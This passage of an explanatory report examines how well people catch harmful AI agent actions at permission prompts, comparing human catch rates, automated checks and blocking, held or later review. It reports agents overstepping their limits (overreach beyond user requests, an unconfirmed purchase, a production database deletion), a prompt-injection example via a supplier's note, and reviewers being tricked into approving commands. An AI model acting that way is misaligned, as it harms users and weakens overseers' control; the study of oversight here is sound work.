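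A single report can be strong evidence if the event is very rare otherwise. If an event appears in one of every 100,000 reports for other drugs, the expected number among 100 reports for a new drug is 0.001, so even one gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 1,000. A single report can also be persuasive if the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they took it again. And if a report suggests that a batch of medicine is contaminated, another patient could be poisoned while reviewers wait for a second case.

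Regulators therefore make exceptions to their statistical rules. EMA's *Signal management* describes a list of inherently serious conditions that medicines often cause, and reports of these get special attention "irrespective of statistical criteria". The FDA treats deaths and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, as possible reasons for closer monitoring. EU companies must cover validated signals in their periodic reports and notify regulators directly of emerging safety issues.

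The difference is between single-item harm, which a reviewer can recognise from one report, and cross-item harm, which shows up only in a comparison of many. Pooling helps with cross-item harm. If it means holding reports back until there are enough to compare, it costs time when one of them is decisive. (An AI agent can likewise do harm through several steps that each look innocent.)

Drug regulators largely avoid this trade-off because they can check a report for signs of urgent danger when it arrives, then add it to the database for later comparison with other reports. In a review process that must approve or reject each item once, a reviewer who decides early can't use what later items would have revealed.

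### Human review of reports that AI has sorted

Regulators and companies receive so many reports that they increasingly use AI to find duplicates, extract details and choose which ones people should read first. The FDA's new system includes AI tools for digitising and redacting reports, and in 2025 the EMA piloted automated literature review and case adjudication.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) convened experts from regulators, industry and universities to produce guidance on how people should supervise such tools. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (CIOMS, 2025) recommends more human review where a mistake would do more harm. An organisation might check a high percentage of the AI's output at first, then less as evidence of good performance builds up. If software that identifies serious cases starts to miss some, people might have to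 review every case it labelled non-serious until they have found and fixed the problem. Missing a serious case matters because it could move the report from the 15-day limit to the 90-day one.

CIOMS warns that very accurate AI can cause the prevalence effect in the people who check it. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Among other remedies, it suggests inserting simulated false positives during training to see whether reviewers spot them, much like a seeded test.

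Few studies in this field have measured whether people and AI together catch more than either would alone. CIOMS reports "limited experience" of such studies and gives two reasons they are difficult. Experts already know about past safety signals, so researchers can't use those signals as a blind test. The right answers are also hard to establish if the aim is to outperform the experts who would normally supply them.

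Test results for the AI alone can mislead too. Important reports are rare, so developers often add extra ones to their test sets. Suppose the AI catches 90% of important reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a test set where half the reports are important, 95% of its flags are correct. The table shows the results for an ordinary set of 10,000 reports, 1% of which are important.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
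|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unimportant | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flags are now correct, so reviewers who read the flagged reports will mostly see false alarms. Important reports are even rarer among the 9,415 that were not flagged. About one in 940 of these is a missed case, so a reviewer who checked them at random would have to read roughly 2,500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

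## How often do people catch harmful actions by AI agents?

In three experiments from 2026, researchers mixed harmful or unwanted actions into an AI agent's requests and recorded which ones people refused. Catch rates ranged from 14% to 76%, and the lowest rate came from the study that used clearly dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran its seeded test to find out whether an automated check could safely replace people's answers to permission prompts in Claude Code. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The automated check, an AI model that reads a proposed action and blocks it if it looks risky, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

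Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

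A high catch rate means little if the check also blocks a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well a check separates harmful actions from harmless ones, of about 3.6. The testers, who caught 13.6%, would have matched that d′ only if they had refused about one harmless command in a million. Their false alarm rate wasn't reported, but it probably wasn't low enough to make their performance good.

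Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. In the Norwegian mammography data, the catch rate fell only from 89% to 82% over nearly 300 cases. Habituation or a growing expectation that the next prompt would be harmless could explain the testers' decline.

But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who had seen 50 may have been hastier from the start. Suppose careful testers always catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always catch 4%. If careful testers made up 80% of those who saw the command early and 5% of those who saw it after 50 prompts, the catch rates would be 16.8% and 4.8%, even though nobody became less careful. Such a complete separation would be surprising, so some of the decline probably came from testers becoming less careful.

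The testers also had little to lose, since the command couldn't damage a project they cared about. A developer protecting a real database might look harder, though a deadline could prevent that. Anthropic warned in an earlier account that the check is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. The 13.6% reflects how people reviewed in this setting, and a careful reviewer could do much better.

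Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones, then 63 manual and 72 automated sessions would be harmful, and the automated check would look slightly worse.

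### What users approve and reject

Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. People may have become less careful, or the rise may reflect a change in which actions still produce a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

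*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traced 105 reports partly to user review. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which can let an action run without the user seeing it, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't make the command's effects clear. Some reports involved both. Reviewing prompts less hastily would not have helped in cases where no prompt appeared.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts. This difference could arise solely because a plan contains more things to object to. If each step independently had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject 39% of 16-step plans.

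A user who rejects a harmful plan hasn't necessarily noticed the harm either. They may reject it only because it uses the wrong software library, then approve a revised version that contains the same harmful step. To calculate a catch rate for plans, researchers would need to know which ones were harmful, and Anthropic's usage figures don't show that.

### Fewer prompts, but more approvals

Ting Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to help them catch harmful actions. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.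 Yan calls these "overreach".

One group decided on every action. A second saw only the ten actions that an AI model had escalated, including all seven overreach actions. The third group began by setting standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each type of action, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never", so one decision could settle a batch of future actions.

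| | Approve every action | AI model selects | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| Overreach refused at a prompt | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The two groups with fewer prompts did not catch more overreach, even though they spent longer on each prompt and a larger share of their prompts involved overreach. People with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the third group and people who approved every action is small enough to be chance.

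The rules seldom decided whether the agent could act, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140. This sent 199 overreach actions back to them as prompts, and they approved 133. They also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more. These people may have felt that the rules already protected them and seen the prompts as a formality. "Never" rules also blocked some actions that people would have refused if prompted, which made their record on the remaining prompts look worse. But that can't explain the overall gap, because the 40% in the last row includes everything the rules blocked.

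Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment. Without them, the difference is similar, at 25.0 points (interval 9.8 to 40.2).

Overreach isn't always harmful. Thirty of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would welcome that call. Excluding the call raises the group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. The session was short, about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, and no real money or messages were involved.

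### Showing what led up to an action

Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain the evidence a reviewer needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file, `report.csv`, to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a reviewer would have to connect the request to the earlier steps to see that sending the file would break the user's rule.

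Eighty unpaid volunteers each reviewed six harmful and six harmless requests, with 20 volunteers using each of four interfaces. The first interface showed a short description, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it if it was sent.

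The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from the study's counts.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
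| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

The catch rate rose by 31 percentage points from the first interface to the last. More than two-thirds of that rise came from participants becoming more willing to refuse actions. If they had kept the plain prompt's d′ of 1.26 and changed only their criterion, they would have caught 67% of harmful actions. The 95% interval for the 0.52 rise in d′ runs from about zero to 1.1, if all decisions are treated as independent. There is therefore stronger evidence that better information made participants more cautious than that it made them better at telling harmful actions from safe ones.

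It is also uncertain whether organising the facts by consequence reduces harmful approvals. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it cut them by 7.9 points compared with the log, with an interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The time saving is a little clearer, at about 5 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0). When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

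Using the consequence display instead of the plain prompt would take reviewers an extra 17 seconds per request. If one request in 200 is harmful and the study's catch rates still apply, that comes to about three hours of extra reading for each additional harmful request caught. The extra time would be worthwhile for bank transfers but probably not for every small edit to a file.

### Plans, live supervision and later checks

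Reviewers can also reduce harm by keeping bad actions from arising. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often when people used plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those actions once they were visible.

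That difference matters when interpreting a catch rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions and people catch 60, leaving 40. If agreeing on a plan halves the attempts and people still catch 60%, only 20 get through, although the reviewers are no better at spotting harm. Chen and colleagues also found that people's interventions depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need a decision, so having a stop button doesn't help if people see no reason to press it.

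Some products ask for approval only when the stakes seem high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's rules for Operator, a web-browsing agent. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Among these studies, Yan's second group comes closest to testing selective prompting. In that group, a model escalated ten of the 18 actions, which spared people eight prompts without clearly changing how much overreach they blocked.

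In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and watched Operator complete eight others, on sites with some manipulative designs. While supervising, they signalled approval by letting the playback continue and disagreement by skipping, so an inattentive viewer approved everything. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervising the agent helped people avoid manipulation but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

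Reviewers can also miss faults when they check the result afterwards, because a faulty result can look finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not expose the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

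Better displays don't necessarily fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way to display the record of an agent's steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that measured only speed or confidence would have judged the display a success.

### What developers say they do

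Interviews help explain why permission prompts get so little attention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A developer who relies on reviewing the result may click through prompts on purpose, expecting to find any problem later. That works for a bad file edit but not for an email that has already been sent.

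*Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |

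These are self-reports, and people are probably less careful than they say. But most say they pay more attention when the risk is higher, as the hospital nurses did with alarms for lethal heart rhythms. If so, an average over all prompts would understate how well they review the dangerous ones. The result for Anthropic's testers counts against this, since their 13.6% came entirely from dangerous commands.

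People who intend to review an agent's actions may skip the review when they are short of time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a faster tool. Others pay less attention when the agent works in an isolated environment, which is reasonable if the isolation holds.

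People who approve more of an agent's actions can also supervise it more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data in which experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupted them more often. They may have stopped judging each step and started watching for signs of trouble. But an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a harmful action, because people also interrupt when they change their minds or want to add a detail.

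### Why the catch rates differ so much

The three experiments gave people quite different jobs:

| Study and condition | Harmful or unwanted share of prompts | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised by consequence | 50% | 76% | 14% |

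The rarity of harmful prompts could explain much of the gap. Hossain and colleagues' participants with the plain prompt had a d′ of 1.26. If their criterion rose from 0.75 to 1.73 while d′ stayed the same, their catch rate would fall from 45% to 13.6% and their false alarm rate from 8% to about 1%. A shift of that size is quite possible, since the criterion moved by 1.8 between medium and low prevalence in the combined laboratory studies of the prevalence effect. Anthropic's testers may therefore have been no worse at recognising danger than Hossain and colleagues' participants. The earlier estimate of 0.8 for the testers' d′ suggests they were worse, but it assumed a false alarm rate of 3% rather than 1%.

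The participants' tasks also differed. Hossain and colleagues' participants only reviewed requests, while Anthropic's testers were doing a coding task that each prompt interrupted. Most users of coding agents are in a similar situation to Anthropic's testers, so the higher catch rates probably overstate how often people catch harmful actions in ordinary use.

The studies also counted different things as misses. Few people would knowingly approve the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. But someone might willingly buy the $25 airport lounge pass that Yan counted as overreach, so some of Yan's "misses" were probably informed choices.

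### Delay, batch size and channel

None of these experiments varied approval delay. The reviewer was already at the screen when the request arrived, so the results don't show how often people catch harmful actions when they return from a meeting to a prompt about work they have half forgotten.

The evidence on batch size is indirect because no experiment gave reviewers the same requests in small and large batches. Anthropic compared testers early and late in a session, but hasty testers may have been more common in the late group. Yan changed the number of prompts, but also which actions triggered them and whether people had set rules first. Chen and colleagues' plan-based strategies changed both when people decided and how much each decision covered.

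*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the only study that directly compared ways of getting a reviewer's attention. Its 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and each saw one of three warnings. People noticed something questionable at a rate of 8.6% with a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a constant reminder beside the agent's answers, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task.

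The order matches the hospital trials, in which people responded more to pop-ups than to icons. But the interrupting alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so it also showed people where to look. The difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance. Li and colleagues describe three randomly assigned groups of about 100 people but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60, so it's hard to know whether the groups were still comparable. They also didn't measure how often each warning made people suspicious of an agent that was working properly, so the alert may have increased false alarms as well as catches.

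## When should an agent wait for approval, and when can review come later?

A reviewer may be in a meeting or asleep when a request arrives, so the system's designer has to decide what the agent does until somebody answers.

### Four arrangements

Suppose an agent is updating the prices in an online shop while the owner is away for the afternoon. Part of the job is to email 400 customers about the change.

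Under blocking approval, the agent writes the email, shows the owner the text and the recipients, and stops until the owner decides.

If the email is a held action, the agent saves the text and recipient list and keeps updating product pages. When the owner returns and approves the email, the software sends the saved version.

The agent can also act first and let the owner review later. It sends the email and changes the pages at once, keeping a log and a copy of each old page. The owner then reads the log and restores the old version of any page that is wrong. Nobody can unsend the email, but a second one can correct it.

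The last option is plan approval with automatic limits. Before leaving, the owner approves the whole job, including which products will change and which customers will hear about it. Software then stops any step outside the set limits, such as a price cut of more than 20%, and lets the other steps run without further approval.

| Arrangement | What the agent does meanwhile | If nobody answers | What can go stale |
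|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval | Waits | Neither the action nor the rest of the job happens | The facts behind the request |
| Held action | Works on anything that doesn't depend on the action | The action doesn't happen, but other work gets done | The prepared action, and any later work that assumed approval |
| Action, then review with undo | Carries on | The action stands, along with any harm | The chance to undo it |
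| Plan approval with automatic limits | Waits for approval of the plan, then carries it out | Usually, no work starts | The plan's assumptions |

Products often combine waiting for approval with later review. Anthropic's documentation describes a plan mode in which Claude Code normally can't edit source code until the user approves its plan. The user can then leave individual actions to an automated check or approve each edit.

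### Approvals that go stale

An approval depends on the facts at the time the reviewer looked. If a colleague changes the price list at two o'clock and the owner approves the email at four, the email may be wrong even though the owner read it carefully. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a short delay can cause this failure when an agent clicks on a screen, because windows can change after the agent has chosen where to click.

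Longer waits make the problem more likely. If relevant facts change at random, once every T hours on average, the chance that something has changed after t hours is:

chance of a stale approval = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If changes happen once every eight hours on average, the chance of at least one change is 10% during a 50-minute meeting and 86% during 16 hours away from work overnight.

Saving a snapshot of the request, as in Pan and Hou's design, guarantees that the software carries out exactly what the reviewer approved, but doesn't show whether the surrounding facts have changed. The system has to check those facts again just before acting, and ask the reviewer again if they no longer hold. Claude Code does this check for one common hazard, the loss of unsaved changes to code. Before a command that would discard them, it looks up whether there are any and passes the answer to its automated check.

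Agents that pause and resume need similar care. Microsoft's computer-use agents can stop to ask a reviewer for clarification, then resume from the paused step, but by then a web page may have changed or logged the user out.

Holding an action also risks wasting work if the agent builds on an approval it never gets. Claude Code users reject 3% of single prompts and 39% of plans. At those rates, if an agent did an hour of work that depended on the answer, it would waste an average of about two minutes for a prompt and 23 minutes for a plan, though some of the work might survive a revised plan. It therefore makes more sense to wait for approval of a plan than of each step.

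### When nobody answers

Some systems wait indefinitely for approval. Anthropic's *Permission policies* says this happens when a developer sets a tool to "always ask". Waiting prevents an unapproved action, but the job may still be unfinished the next morning.

Other systems deny an action if no reviewer approves it. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the documentation for an agent called Grok Bot, an approval request has no time limit if the user started the work in a chat. If a scheduled routine or an incoming message started it, the request expires after 30 minutes and the agent doesn't perform the action. When Microsoft's software flags that hidden instructions on a screen may be manipulating an agent, it emails a reviewer and stops the run if nobody replies in time. In unattended runs, Claude Code immediately denies any action that needs approval, unless the developer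 has set up a way to approve actions.

A few systems approve by default. Jules, a coding agent from Google, shows its plan before writing code, but if the user navigates away, a timer eventually approves the plan, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Agno's *HITL Timeout Example* shows developers how to set a similar rule for steps in their own agents. If 30% of plans time out this way, a reviewer who catches 40% of the bad plans they read will catch only 28% of all bad plans. In January 2026, Google added a second AI agent to critique plans that no person has to approve, according to Releasebot's *Jules Release Notes* (2026). Jules also works on a copy of the user's code, so a bad plan may do little harm beyond wasting time.

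When an approval request expires, the default should be whichever outcome is easiest to reverse, which isn't always refusal. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user had told the agent to make a plan first, then switched to another task. Cursor requested permission to enter plan mode, the request expired after 15 seconds, and Cursor reported to the agent that the user had rejected it. The user came back to find that the agent had skipped the plan. In this case the default should have been to make the plan, because that was easier to reverse.

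Software should also distinguish unanswered requests from refused ones. If the agent treats a timeout as a refusal, it may abandon a good approach. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which describes an automated reviewer for the coding agent Codex, says the software reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

### A rule for choosing

A simple rule, meant as an illustration rather than an established formula, shows what the choice between blocking and later review depends on. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the size of the harm, and D the loss from the delay that blocking causes. Reviewers catch a share s₁ of harmful actions under blocking approval and a share s₂ in later review, when a share r of the harm is still reversible.

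Blocking prevents pHs₁ of expected harm per action, and later review prevents pHs₂r. Ignoring false refusals, blocking is better when:

pH(s₁ − s₂r) > D

Suppose one action in 500 is harmful (p = 0.002) and each harmful action costs $50,000, so the expected harm is $100 per action. Let s₁ be 15%, close to the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and assume a more careful reviewer later catches 60%.

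Blocking prevents $15 of expected harm per action. If 90% of the harm is still reversible when the later review happens, that review prevents $54, so it is the better choice even if waiting costs nothing. If only 10% is reversible, later review prevents $6, and blocking is better as long as the wait costs less than $9 per action. For a user who loses $90 an hour while the agent is idle, that means a wait of less than six minutes.

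With these catch rates, and if waiting for approval has no downside, the two arrangements are equally good when r is s₁/s₂, or 25%. Because r falls with time, later review is better only if it happens before r reaches 25%. If half of the remaining reversible harm becomes permanent each day, that takes two days.

Each type of action needs its own values of r and H. Averaged over hundreds of file edits and a few emails, r might be 0.9, which would favour reviewing everything later, even though r for the emails alone might be close to zero.

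### Holding an action for a careful look

Holding an action until someone has reviewed it carefully can avoid the weaknesses of both blocking and later review. A person who keeps answering blocking prompts in the middle of other work may catch little, and a careful review after the action may come too late to reverse the harm. In the example, holding the action prevents pHs₂, or $60 of harm per action.

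The 60% catch rate is an assumption, because none of the agent experiments tested whether people catch more when they review the same actions later. More time and context might help, but programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed defects in finished work. Some reviewers also won't look at all. If reviewers overall read one log in four and catch 60% of the harmful actions in those logs, s₂ is only 15%, the same as s₁. The table shows the expected harm that each arrangement prevents per action, before subtracting any losses from delay.

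| Catch rate in later or held review (s₂) | Share of harm still reversible (r) | Blocking | Action, then review | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | $15 | $54 | $60 |
| 60% | 10% | $15 | $6 | $60 |
| 15% | 90% | $15 | $13.50 | $15 |
| 15% | 10% | $15 | $1.50 | $15 |

If s₂ is only 15%, later review never prevents more harm than blocking. When 90% of the harm is reversible, it prevents $1.50 less harm per action than blocking does. If the user's time is worth $90 an hour, later review would still be the better choice if blocking made the user wait more than a minute. When 10% is reversible, the gap is $13.50, so the wait would have to be longer than nine minutes.

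The argument for holding irreversible actions depends less on the assumption. Even if careful review catches no more than a hurried answer to a prompt, holding prevents as much harm as blocking and lets the agent do other work. If the reviewer never looks, a held action never runs, so holding also prevents harm that an unread log would leave in place.

Holding does delay the action itself. In the first row of the table, holding beats later review only if that delay costs less than $6, and postponing a repair to a website that is losing sales might cost far more. Holding also helps little when all the remaining work depends on the answer, because the agent has to wait anyway.

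Careful review also takes people's time, which costs $15 per action if each review takes ten minutes at $90 an hour. Holding would still leave a net benefit of $45 in the first two rows, but later review in the second row would cost $9 more than it saved. If the potential harm were $5,000 instead of $50,000, careful review of every action would cost more than it saved under either arrangement.

### Why some actions should wait

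Waiting for approval matters most for actions that nobody can fully undo. OpenAI's 2025 *Operator System Card* described sorting the web agent's tasks by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was supposed to ask before completing a purchase, even though a mistake such as buying the wrong shoes is fairly mild.

Some actions are only partly reversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes plans whose steps the system can compensate for if something goes wrong. For example, a refund can compensate for a mistaken charge. But if an agent sends a customer's medical details to a stranger, an apology doesn't undo the disclosure. A stop button may not help either. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* advises users to consider an action done once it has reached an external system.

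Designers can make more actions reversible, for example by having an agent move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, or save a backup before changing a database. In the example with a 60% catch rate, raising the reversible share from 10% to 90% increases the harm prevented by later review from $6 to $54 per action.

Approval beforehand also makes it clearer who is responsible. In a group chat, Grok Bot accepts approval only from the person whose message it is answering. This avoids the confusion in the Houston hospital study, where alerts sent to two clinicians were more likely to go unopened. But a recorded approval doesn't prove the person had real control. Someone who clicks "allow" on a script they can't read may be blamed for harm they had no practical way to foresee.

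Another argument is that some decisions depend on facts only the user knows. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't supply information missing from the user's request. The shop owner may know that a supplier is about to change its prices again, which would make the email premature.

Blocking an agent until a user approves works only if the software enforces it. In early 2025, Operator made a purchase for a journalist without requesting the required confirmation. According to the NZ Herald, OpenAI told the journalist that the agent had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it occasionally failed to ask. A newer product, ChatGPT Wallet, relies less on the agent to ask. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the payment network issues the agent a payment token only after the user has approved the purchase.

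### What waiting costs

Many deployed agents do work that isn't urgent. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers between July and October 2025. Of the 53 deployed systems for which developers answered the question about response time, 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. The researchers also studied 20 systems in depth. Fifteen could run asynchronously, and some of those processed requests hourly or overnight. The other five, which included voice agents, had to respond in real time.

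This suggests that D is often small, but the survey asked how long the agent could take to respond, not how long it could wait for a person. Someone willing to wait ten minutes for an answer may not accept a ten-minute wait at each of six prompts. Agents also did less on their own in 2025, when 68% of those in the survey carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that asked for approval every ten steps during a 500-step task would stop about 50 times.

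Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check, called auto mode, ship about 25% more code changes than those who don't. This may be partly because more productive programmers are more likely to choose auto mode.

Too many stops for approval can also weaken the oversight they are meant to provide. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers describe three ways Codex users respond to frequent prompts. Some switch to full access, which removes the restrictions on what the agent's commands can reach. Others write overly broad rules, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", and some approve commands they don't understand.

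Anthropic similarly found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" expands an agent's permissions, and that products offer no principled way to narrow them again. They attribute a Replit agent's deletion of a company's production database in July 2025 to settings that gave the agent too much access.

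The catch rate under blocking should therefore include sessions in which users have turned prompts off. If people catch 15% of harmful actions when prompts appear, but a quarter of sessions run without prompts, the overall catch rate is about 11%. Blocking every action could even catch fewer harmful actions than blocking only a few that users accept as worth the interruption.

### What products do now

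Coding products have largely stopped requiring human approval for routine actions. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default. The agent can read files and edit most files in its project without review, and an automated check covers most other actions. The check's default rules block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. If the check returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

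A user can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action in the conversation, and that approval normally covers only one action. The user can also set a boundary, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but the automated check rereads the conversation each time to find it, so the boundary can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

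Codex depends more on a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections its commands can reach. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals, leaving three for a person to handle.

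These checks reduce the value of waiting for human approval. If a check stops 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in its test, the expected harm in the example drops from $100 to $11 per action. When 10% of the harm is reversible, waiting for a person's approval is then worth about $1 per action instead of $9. The value may be even lower, because Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the check had missed.

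Claude Code and Codex both return control to people when the automated check keeps blocking actions. Claude Code goes back to permission prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts its current work after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The Codex user can approve a blocked action for one retry, but the automated reviewer checks it again and can still block it.

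Automated checks miss things too. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which people or other AI systems tricked the Codex reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also never checks actions inside the sandbox.

Agents that handle email, documents and money ask for approval more often. Mistral's agent stops before it creates, changes, sends or deletes anything in an outside service, unless the user has pre-authorised that function. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes several permission levels, from asking before the agent even reads from an app to allowing all actions. Grok Bot holds some actions until the user approves them. For example, if a scheduled routine writes an email from the agent's own address, the email stays a draft until the user presses "Send".

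Companies differ on whether users must approve each purchase an agent makes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check, such as a fingerprint or face scan. Grok Bot can use a saved card at checkout without approval each time, and xAI tells users who want to approve every payment not to save the card. But Constantin reports that OpenAI eventually expects users to hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

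## How should approval requests be grouped, delivered and tested?

After deciding which of an agent's actions a person should review, a designer has to choose how to present the requests and how to find out what reviewers catch. Researchers have tested only a few of these choices on people who supervise agents.

| Design choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Show the user's instructions, the exact action and the steps that led to it | Tested on agents: reviewers caught more harmful requests |
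| Have users set standing rules for each kind of consequence | Tested on agents: users blocked less overreach |
| Interrupt for urgent, serious requests and list the rest | Inferred from hospital alerts |
| Put the riskiest requests first | Inferred from code review |
| Limit the pace of review and allow breaks | Inferred from airports and breast screening |
| Score individual reviewers with seeded tests | Inferred from airports |
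| Require a decision on each item instead of offering "approve all" | Untested |
| Cap each reviewer's load | Untested, apart from a simulation |
| Tell a returning reviewer what has changed | Untested |

### Which requests belong together

Suppose the owner of the online shop described earlier comes back to 40 actions waiting for approval: 37 price changes, a refund, an email to 400 customers and the deletion of some old customer records.

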